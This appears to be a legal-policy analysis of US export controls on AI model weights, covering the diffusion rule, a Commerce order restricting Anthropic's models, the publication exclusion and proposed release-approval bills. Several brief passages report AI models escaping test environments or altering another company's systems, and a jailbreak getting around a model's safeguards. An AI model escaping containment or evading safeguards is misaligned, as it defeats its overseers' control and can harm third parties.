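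A more serious weakness is that Note 2 compared models by training operations, not by ability. BIS believed that closed developers had private methods that produced better models from the same computing power. With such methods, a company might use 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a closed model that was better than every open one. If an open model had been trained with 4 × 10²⁶, Note 2 would still have exempted the closed model, even though people would have had good reason to steal it. Note 2 could also have exempted a closed model that was weaker overall but much better at one dangerous task, such as finding flaws in software.

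Published weights had a further advantage in how developers counted operations. Developers often train a new model partly on text written by an older model. If more than 10 per cent of the training used unpublished data from a single older model, the developer had to add the operations for generating that data and, unless the older model's weights were published, the operations for training that model.

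Suppose a developer trained a new model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, half of them on unpublished text from an older model. The older model had taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and 10²⁴ to write the text. If the older model was closed, the total was 1.11 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. If it was open, its training didn't count, and the total was 6.1 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. The developer could have avoided the control by using text from an open model instead of a closed one.

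### How the rule ended

The rule took legal effect in January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. The Trump administration dropped it 48 hours before that date, citing its "burdensome" requirements, according to the compliance research company Kharon. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* says that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule.

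Commerce called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI. In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, Kessler promised a strategy of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. They objected to the rule's burdens and its effect on American leadership, not to its treatment of open weights.

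Formal removal took another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier described this project as a plan to rescind parts of the diffusion rule and then issue a simpler framework.

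Meanwhile, the licence requirement for closed weights was still law, although nobody enforced it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether Commerce's announcement was a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. Commerce argued that it had done no more than begin rescinding the diffusion rule and tell the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

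GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026). It accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final, but held that the blanket non-enforcement policy was final. That policy removed obligations from every company the diffusion rule covered, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that introduced the new controls on remote computing. It described the rescission as formalising the decision of May 2025.

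Published weights remained outside the EAR throughout because BIS had never changed section 734.7. The exemptions in Notes 1 and 2 disappeared with the entry they belonged to. If BIS writes a new entry for closed weights, it will have to decide again whether to exempt privately retrained open models and closed models that an open model has surpassed.

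## Can a developer escape export controls on weights by publishing them?

The argument that it can has three steps:

1. BIS can require a licence to export private weights.
2. Once the developer has published the weights, they are no longer subject to the EAR.
3. The developer does not need BIS's permission to publish.

If all three steps are right, a developer can end a control on its weights by posting the file. Section 734.7 supports the second step, as long as the developer lets people pass the file on. The first and third depend largely on the is-informed letter, which BIS can send to a single company at any time. Commerce first used one against an AI model in June 2026.

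### How an is-informed letter works

An is-informed letter imposes a licence requirement on its recipient immediately. BIS can use one to avoid the delay of writing a rule (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letters are confidential, and a rival with an equally capable product does not have to comply.

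The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026. S&P Global (2026) also reports a complaint from the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, that BIS increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

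BIS can send a letter requiring a licence for an item that no entry on the Commerce Control List describes (an "EAR99" item). Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which Commerce used in June, covers "any item subject to the EAR". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS may require a licence under this section if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Private weights are subject to the EAR even when they are EAR99, so BIS can control them this way immediately. But section 744.22(b) gives BIS no power over items outside the EAR, such as published weights.

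### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was good at hacking and had kept it from wide release. On 9 June 2026 it launched Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

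Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country, or to a foreign person anywhere. This included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

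Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) and a provision of ECRA that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the ECRA power before. Lutnick did not rely on ECCN 4E091, the diffusion rule's entry for closed weights, although it was still on the control list in June.

Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but the order covered every foreigner. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that ECRA requires.

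Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed the government was reacting to a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that it could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could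 find without a jailbreak.

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it too. Fable 5 stayed under control, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and the models returned the next day. It was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick again reserved his rights, so the law firm Spencer Fane considers the risk of another control only deferred in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

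One customer had sued by then. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with developers in Canada (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*), filed its case in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., on 23 June and asked the judge to set the order aside. Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform, and that the order exceeded Commerce's powers under ECRA (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which the Berman Amendment protects from sanctions.

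Legion dropped the suit after access returned, so the case produced no ruling on whether Commerce had the power to issue the order. Legion's lawyers confirm the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### Did Anthropic export anything?

Lutnick assumed in his order that Anthropic exports a model when a foreigner uses it over the internet. BIS's earlier advisory opinions on remote software suggest that such use is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June.

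The Harvard Law Review essay adds two arguments from the text of the EAR and BIS's explanation of it. First, BIS wrote in 2016 that a person does not receive technology merely by having "theoretical or potential access" to it, because the technology has to be revealed, and someone using Fable 5 never sees the weights. Second, the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it, so it is hard to see why hosted access should be a deemed export just because someone could copy a model through its answers.

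Commerce's best argument is still that a model can be copied through its answers. In *distillation*, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. But distillation takes a deliberate campaign, and the order also covered a foreigner asking a single question.

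Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could instead treat some of the model's answers as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build controlled hacking software might qualify. To justify blocking all answers, BIS would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not hold back the dangerous ones. In his letter, Lutnick did not mention individual answers or name the controlled items they would help to produce.

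In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority to do so. The bill is modest evidence of that, since Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

The order had a stronger legal basis for foreign employees who could open the weights themselves, because weights are the clearest example of technology in an AI model. Its basis was weak for ordinary customers, so a developer whose hosted service is under a similar order may have a good case against it without publishing anything.

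### Did section 734.7 give Anthropic a way out?

Section 734.7 exempts widely disseminated software, but only if people can download it and pass it on. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, none of whom could do either with the weights, so it had not disseminated the software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the section a "plausible out" for Anthropic, but the essay's best argument against the order is that users never see the weights, which also implies that Anthropic had not published them.

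Section 734.7 could still be useful in reply to Commerce. If every answer released the model's technology, Anthropic had been releasing that technology to anyone who signed up, and the definition of "published" includes subscriptions that any individual can obtain. Commerce would then have to explain why the technology had not been published, perhaps by arguing that customers received only fragments of it. The reply works only if Commerce's theory of release is right, and it is weaker for Mythos 5, which had a more limited release.

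A model's individual answers are a simpler case. If a user posts an answer on a public website for anyone to share, that text is published. Posting it does not publish answers the model has yet to generate.

Anthropic could have used the exclusion only by publishing the weights of both models. That would have let anyone strip the safeguards from their own copy, when the government was apparently worried that one technique could get around them. Anthropic would also have lost the records it keeps for 30 days to detect and study jailbreaks. Publishing the weights would have been far riskier than supervised access, but the EAR would have restricted it less.

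### The release of GLM-5.2

On 16 June, four days after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai posted the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026) both give this date. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, give 13 June, but only Z.ai's paying subscribers got the model that day.

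GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights in a file of 1.51 terabytes. On its Hugging Face page, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, Z.ai advertised the model as having "no regional limits". In the second half of June, a programmer in Brazil could not use Fable 5 even on Anthropic's servers, where the company could monitor for misuse, but she could download GLM-5.2 and, with enough computing power, run it unmonitored.

This did not necessarily give her a substitute for Fable 5. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.2 scored lower than Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (40.5 to 49.8), and higher on a mathematics competition (99.2 to 95.7). Z.ai did not compare it with Fable 5. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that advanced abilities were already spreading beyond one American company, but concedes that the Chinese releases do not prove that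 Chinese models match Mythos.

Z.ai also did not escape any control by publishing its weights, because Lutnick's letter bound only Anthropic and the diffusion rule covered only closed models. The four House members identified the policy problem when they asked the Commerce Department whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability that worried the department in Fable 5.

### Could a letter stop a planned release?

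Suppose a developer in California announces that it will post a model's weights on Friday, and on Wednesday it receives a letter with the same wording as Anthropic's.

The weights are still private, so the letter takes effect. The developer needs a licence to send them to a partner abroad. If weights count as technology, it also needs one before a foreign engineer on its staff can access them. The staff restriction alone could disrupt the release. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad, although those who have become citizens or permanent residents are not foreign persons under the EAR.

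The upload itself may not need an export licence, because BIS's guidance suggests that publishing doesn't require one. Commerce would answer that BIS wrote the guidance for scientific papers and that the weights were subject to the EAR when the letter arrived.

The developer has the better argument under the present rules. An is-informed letter applies the EAR to one company and does not amend them. The government changed the regulations to keep encryption software and gun files under the EAR after publication, which it would hardly have needed to do if a letter were enough. Commerce might instead rely directly on ECRA, which may allow more than BIS's regulations now cover. That would be a new use of the Act, and a letter blocking publication would also raise a prior restraint problem.

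| What the developer wants to do | Could a letter stop it? |
|---|---|
| Send private weights to a partner abroad | Yes |
| Let foreign staff open private weights | Yes, if weights are technology |
| Sell foreigners hosted access to a private model | Disputed |
| Post the weights for anyone to download | Probably not under the present rules, but the point is untested |
| Go on sharing weights it has already posted | No |

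Few developers would want to test this by publishing the weights first. Executives could face criminal charges if they were wrong, and the company could not take the weights back. Anthropic obeyed its letter within hours, although it had good arguments that hosted access is not an export. A cautious developer would postpone the release and ask a court for a ruling, but the dispute might end before the court ruled. Legion sued 11 days after the order, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. A letter could therefore delay a release even if it could not lawfully prevent one.

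A letter that arrives after the upload is too late. A developer that expects a letter therefore has a reason to publish sooner, perhaps with less testing, and officials have a reason to act before they finish evaluating the model. Commerce also has to know that a release is coming, which is easier if the developer announces it or shares the model with the government first.

### What a developer gains and loses by publishing

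Even if a developer can lawfully escape export controls by publishing its weights, doing so is expensive for a company that sells access to its model. Anthropic was worth more than $900 billion in June 2026, according to News Times, and hosted access to its models was central to its business. If it had posted Fable 5's weights, any cloud company could have offered the same model without paying to train it. NVIDIA, for example, was offering GLM-5.2 on its own website 16 days after Z.ai posted the weights.

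A developer that publishes its weights can still make money by selling other products or services. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling the technology around them. Z.ai sells coding subscriptions, and it gave subscribers access to GLM-5.2 three days before everyone else. Free weights also attract users. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to a majority in 2026.

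The other main drawbacks of publishing are the loss of secrecy and control. A rival can download an open model and train it further, rather than having to distil a closed one by asking it millions of questions. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can post a corrected version but cannot withdraw the old one.

A developer also cannot escape liability or state law by publishing. The exclusion covers only the EAR. Graylin and Rosenwasser list several other legal risks:

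- California has had a safety law for the most advanced models since January 2026. New York's follows in 2027, and Illinois passed one in May 2026. The California and Illinois laws require developers to report safety incidents.
- Another California law requires developers to disclose information about their training data.
- Colorado requires reasonable care.
- Florida has sued OpenAI, claiming that its product was defective.

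Publishing may make some of these duties harder to meet, because the developer of an open model cannot see how people use it and may hear of an incident only from others. If someone sues over a harm, the developer might argue that a user altered the model, but the plaintiff could answer that the developer made the alteration possible and gave up any means of stopping it.

Publishing has a real but limited benefit. Foreign customers and staff can use published weights without worrying that Commerce will cut them off. Under the diffusion rule, a company could also have freed its rivals' weaker closed models from the controls by publishing a stronger one. But the developer's next model will be subject to the EAR while it remains private. The June order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic ended it by negotiating. To escape it by publishing, the company would have had to give away its newest models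 permanently. Publishing makes more sense for a developer that already planned to release its weights, or one that faces a long ban on a model it no longer expects to sell.

### Has anyone published weights to avoid export controls?

Commentators have linked several releases to the June order, but none is clearly a case of a developer publishing weights to free them from the EAR. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard three models as responses to the order: GLM-5.2, Fugu Ultra from the Japanese company Sakana AI, and an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government. Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as offering advanced capability "without the risk of export controls".

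These developers were appealing to customers who feared losing access to American models. The order did not cover the developers' own products. Z.ai could hardly have trained a model of that size in four days, and it had already released GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, so it had probably planned to release GLM-5.2 anyway. The order may have influenced its advertising more than its decision to publish.

American developers have had little reason to publish weights to escape export controls. BIS never enforced its only general control on weights, and the order to Anthropic did not last long. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do under a lasting control. Such a motive would also be hard to prove, because a developer could cite competition or research, and the test in section 734.7 does not depend on motive.

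### Open weights and the voluntary review

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. When a congressman asked in July what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

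The US government's AI risk review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. The campaign aimed to prevent export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, which some officials wanted in retaliation for distillation. MacCarthy thinks the campaign went too far, since the government can test open models without banning them.

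MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy doesn't think that letting anyone download version 1.2 justifies testing it less thoroughly.

Testers can measure what a model can do without its safeguards. That information is most useful before publication, while the developer can still decide to keep the weights private. A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, but a stronger reply is that testers can measure the model with its safeguards removed.

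The government had disclosed little about the programme when MacCarthy wrote on 13 August, so it is uncertain how complete the exclusion was or whether it still applies. Officials were then considering other measures against open models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, and that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions on open-weight models. Adding a company to the Entity List would not stop anyone from downloading weights it had published.

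If the exclusion remains, the government may get a month's notice of a closed model but no notice of an open one, even though an is-informed letter can affect an open model's weights only if it arrives before they are published.

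## How could the exclusion be narrowed?

BIS could amend section 734.7 of the EAR, or Congress could pass a law that applies to published weights even though the EAR exclude them. Most of the 2025 and 2026 bills take the second approach and treat a model's release as a safety issue rather than an export issue.

| Design | Trigger | Duty | Who decides | Model or proponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New paragraph in section 734.7 | Weights above a compute or capability threshold | Get a licence before publishing | BIS | The gun-file rule |
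| Advance notice | The same threshold | Tell BIS before publishing | The developer, unless BIS steps in | The encryption notice |
| Testing or approval before release | Release of an advanced model | Pass tests or get approval | A new federal regulator | The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills |
| General safety law for open and closed models | Training operations and the developer's size | Publish safety plans and reports, and hire auditors | The developer, subject to emergency orders | The FRONTIER bill |
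| Limits on hosting and use | A model fails a federal review | Platforms and cloud companies stop offering it | The reviewing agency | MacCarthy |

### Adding a paragraph to section 734.7

BIS could add a paragraph on model weights after the ones on encryption and gun files, but it would have to change other provisions too, including the fundamental research exclusion in section 734.8. Without a matching exception there, a developer that had decided to publish could argue that its weights were research and therefore outside the EAR. Commerce closed both exclusions to encryption software in 1996 for this reason.

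BIS would also have to create a licence requirement. No entry on the control list covers weights, so even published weights that stayed subject to the EAR would seldom need a licence. And BIS would have to state that posting weights online is an export.

Choosing a threshold is harder. The Center for European Policy Analysis asked in late 2024 whether controls should cover open or closed AI models, and whether they should depend on computing power or capabilities. A developer can count training operations before it releases a model, but that count doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. A capability threshold comes closer to measuring danger, but a developer can't know whether its model is covered until somebody has tested it.

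A notice requirement would help only if developers had to wait before publishing. Someone who publishes non-standard encryption code can e-mail BIS and post the code at once, so officials may learn of it no sooner than anyone else. The same rule would be of little use for weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published. With a waiting period, BIS would have time to impose a licence requirement through an is-informed letter. In practice, BIS could then require a licence whenever it chose, so this option is less mild than it looks.

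Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and that they would do little about misuse inside the United States. It recommends judging each model separately. The objection to identity checks applies most strongly to a rule that lets foreigners receive weights only if they have been approved. A single decision before publication would not require these checks, but it would allow only full release or no release.

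In August 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

### What BIS could do without Congress

The publication exclusion is BIS's own regulation, so BIS can amend it if ECRA gives the agency enough power over published weights. Cremean writes that Congress deliberately drafted ECRA broadly, with emerging technologies and China in mind, and that courts tend to uphold agency decisions on exports. BIS has narrowed the exclusion before, when it added the gun-file paragraph in 2020, after ECRA became law.

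BIS could act quickly because ECRA lets it issue a rule without first inviting public comment. The same provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4821, also rules out most ordinary court review of the agency's decisions, although a developer could still bring a constitutional claim. BIS would have to send the finished rule to Congress, which could vote to overturn it.

Section 4817, the power over emerging technologies that Lutnick cited against Anthropic, has more conditions. Before BIS identifies a technology under this section, several departments must take part and the public must have a chance to comment. The departments must also weigh foreign development of the technology and the likely effects of a control. Both factors count against restricting a model if foreign laboratories already publish similar ones.

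Section 4817 also bars Commerce from using this power to control anything exempted by section 1702(b) of the sanctions statute, including the "informational materials" of the Berman Amendment. The amendment doesn't otherwise limit ECRA. If published weights are informational materials, as Legion argued about Fable 5, BIS would have to rely on its general powers instead. No court has decided whether published weights qualify.

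A challenger would probably also argue that such a large step needs clearer authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance, and a power to decide which AI models Americans may publish could well qualify. BIS would answer that ECRA expressly covers software and technology. It could also cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied this requirement to national security or foreign policy.

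BIS has a stronger case if its rule covers only a few models and it can identify a foreign military danger. ECRA gives much weaker support to a general safety licence, because the Act is about exports. Officials need a different statute if they fear that a model will help a criminal in the United States or escape its operator's control.

### Bills based on export law

The ENFORCE Act of 2024 would have settled part of this question by amending ECRA to expressly let BIS control exports of AI systems that threaten national security. Representative Michael McCaul and colleagues from both parties proposed the bill, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in May 2024, but it went no further and lapsed when that Congress ended.

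CEPA, apparently describing this bill, noted that it did not say which models BIS should restrict. CEPA also thought the administration might not need the bill, and in January 2025 BIS did control closed weights without it. The bill would have strengthened BIS's authority over open weights but left section 734.7 unchanged, so BIS would still have had to decide whether to amend that section.

Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, is a much blunter proposal that would ban exports of AI technology to China and imports of AI technology developed there. The bans would apply regardless of a model's size or capability. Posting weights publicly makes them available in China, so the export ban could cover ordinary publication. The import ban could make it a crime for an American to download a Chinese model such as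 DeepSeek's. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

### Bills that cover open and closed models alike

Other bills would regulate the release itself without changing the EAR. A 2024 Senate bill, S. 5616, proposed an AI Safety Review Office to oversee advanced models, chips and rented computing together. A 2025 bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal explicitly covers open release. It would require developers of the most advanced models to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over their weights and training data on request. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, nobody could deploy such a model, "including open-source release", without complying.

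The FRONTIER Act has gone through two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the first, which went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and treats open weights as follows:

- To "deploy" a model includes making it available to others for modification or copying, which describes an open release well. Sharing it mainly for testing doesn't count.
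- Releasing weights is one of the bill's examples of a "substantial modification", if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that already sells hosted access would then have to report again before or when it posts the weights.
- Developers must protect only "nonpublic" weights from theft, so the bill does not treat publication as a security failure.

A developer's duties increase with its revenue and AI spending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer of a covered model must publish a report on its capabilities, restrictions and risks. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and undergo yearly audits. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must hire a federally licensed organisation to assess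 its models continuously.

None of this requires permission to publish, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's deployment after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, such as help with a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. To prevent the release of open weights, the order would have to come before the upload.

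The July version would also have made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict an advanced model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. BIS could no longer have used an is-informed letter for that purpose, though it might still have used one for another reason, such as use by a foreign military.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally attached to the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two stronger proposals as they stood on 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that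 seemed unacceptably dangerous.

SAFE AI is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors announced their outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

Hashim and colleagues mention no special rule for open weights in any of the three bills. A requirement that applies to "release" would naturally cover posting the weights. It is less clear whether a company approved to offer a model as a hosted service would need a second approval to publish its weights. It should, because users could then remove the safeguards that the regulator had tested. SAFE AI would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. That could discourage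 publication more than the tests would, since the developer of an open model cannot monitor or switch off the copies.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would restrict the government more. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. If this standard applied to open weights, officials would have to win in court before the upload, perhaps without time to test the model. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft. It also says it opposes a ban on open weights, but *open weights* (Masnick, 2026) argues that the restrictions the company favours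 would remove what makes such models useful.

### Which form of approval suits weights?

Mark and Scher's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) names three systems that a licensing law could copy. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design before anyone may sell it. The Food and Drug Administration approves medicines in stages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to show how they will prevent accidents.

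Staged approval suits weights best because some stages of a release are much easier to reverse than others. A company could begin with hosted access, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if neither stage had revealed a serious danger. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which the degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Staged approval would delay releases, and small developers that cannot afford to run a hosted service would find the first stage especially hard.

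### Equal review, and limits on hosting

MacCarthy wants Congress to make the government's voluntary review permanent and compulsory, and to apply it to both open and closed models. He argues that publishing weights is a separate business decision that doesn't remove a model's ordinary risks. For instance, cybersecurity researchers say the Chinese open model Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

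MacCarthy opposes banning open models as a class but would ban any model, open or closed, that failed review. Companies that distribute or run models, such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, would be responsible for complying. People might still find copies, but he expects ordinary businesses would avoid a model they could get only underground. He would also make compliance a condition of access to the American market, partly to give the United States something to offer China in talks on AI safety.

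Unlike a change to section 734.7, this design covers models that foreign companies have already published abroad. But it is hard to draft, because anyone can retrain a banned model slightly and post the result under a new name. The law would have to ban altered versions too, and define how much alteration makes a different model.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, agrees that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to act, but he wants the government to drop failing export controls. Sharma reports another variant, which would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The threat of lawsuits, rather than a ban, would then discourage hosting, and each host would have to judge the risk for itself.

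Commerce may not need a new law to restrict foreign models. Under a 2019 executive order, it can forbid transactions in technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. But the power would not apply to American models, and the Berman Amendment limits it because it rests on the sanctions statute.

A complete ban on open weights could likewise forbid developers to publish them, platforms to host them, or users to download them. Only a ban on publishing resembles an export control, and it would not apply to Chinese developers working in China. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a complete ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

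The question of sovereignty matters most to other governments. A ministry that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to worry that an American company will switch it off in response to an export order, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If the United States stopped its developers from publishing model weights, that ministry would have more reason to choose a Chinese model.

### A sample clause

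BIS could write a new paragraph (d) for section 734.7 along these lines, with a matching exception in section 734.8:

> (1) This paragraph covers the weights of an AI model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used to train any earlier model from which the developer derived it.
>
> (2) Anyone who intends to publish covered weights must notify BIS at least 30 days beforehand and give it access to the model.
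>
> (3) Within those 30 days, BIS may require a licence for publication, but only if it first finds in writing that the model without its safeguards gives substantially more help with a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon than any published model does.
>
> (4) Paragraph (a) applies to covered weights only if BIS has received this notice and has either made no such finding in time or granted a licence.
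>
> (5) This paragraph does not cover exact copies of weights that someone has already published lawfully.

The clause uses training operations to decide who must give notice, and capability to decide who needs a licence. The comparison with published models follows NTIA's idea of marginal risk. The July FRONTIER text is stricter on this point because it disregards information available elsewhere only when the other source is not an AI model, so a developer could not use that exception by pointing to a rival's open model.

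The deadline and the written finding answer some of the objections courts raised to encryption licences. Vagle argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. One important protection is the right to appeal to a court. Congress can give courts the power to hear such appeals, but BIS, as an agency, cannot. The July FRONTIER bill let a developer challenge an emergency order in the federal courts in Washington, D.C.

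### Three releases under the clause

Suppose three developers want to publish weights. The formula from the diffusion rule, six operations for each weight and each piece of training data, gives these totals:

- **A frontier model.** A California company trains a model with 1 trillion weights on 40 trillion pieces of text, which takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations.
- **A small fine-tuned model.** After the company publishes that model, a five-person firm in Ohio trains it further on 1 billion pieces of text from contracts. This adds 6 × 10²¹ operations, one 40,000th of the original total.
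- **A university model.** A biology group trains a model with 3 billion weights on 300 billion pieces of protein data, to design new proteins. This takes 5.4 × 10²¹ operations.

The result depends heavily on the threshold:

| Release | More than 10²⁶ operations | Dangerous ability beyond published models | More than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier model** | Covered, even if an equal model is already public | Covered only if tests show such an ability | Covered if the company is large enough |
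| **Fine-tuned model** | Covered, because the original training counts | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| **University model** | Not covered, whatever it can do | Covered if it can design a dangerous toxin, for example | Not covered |

Under the sample clause, the California company must give notice. If a Chinese laboratory has already published an equally capable model, BIS cannot make the finding and the company publishes a month later. A licence requirement based on operations alone would have restricted the company for no benefit. But if the company had found a way to train the same model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, it would not have had to give notice.

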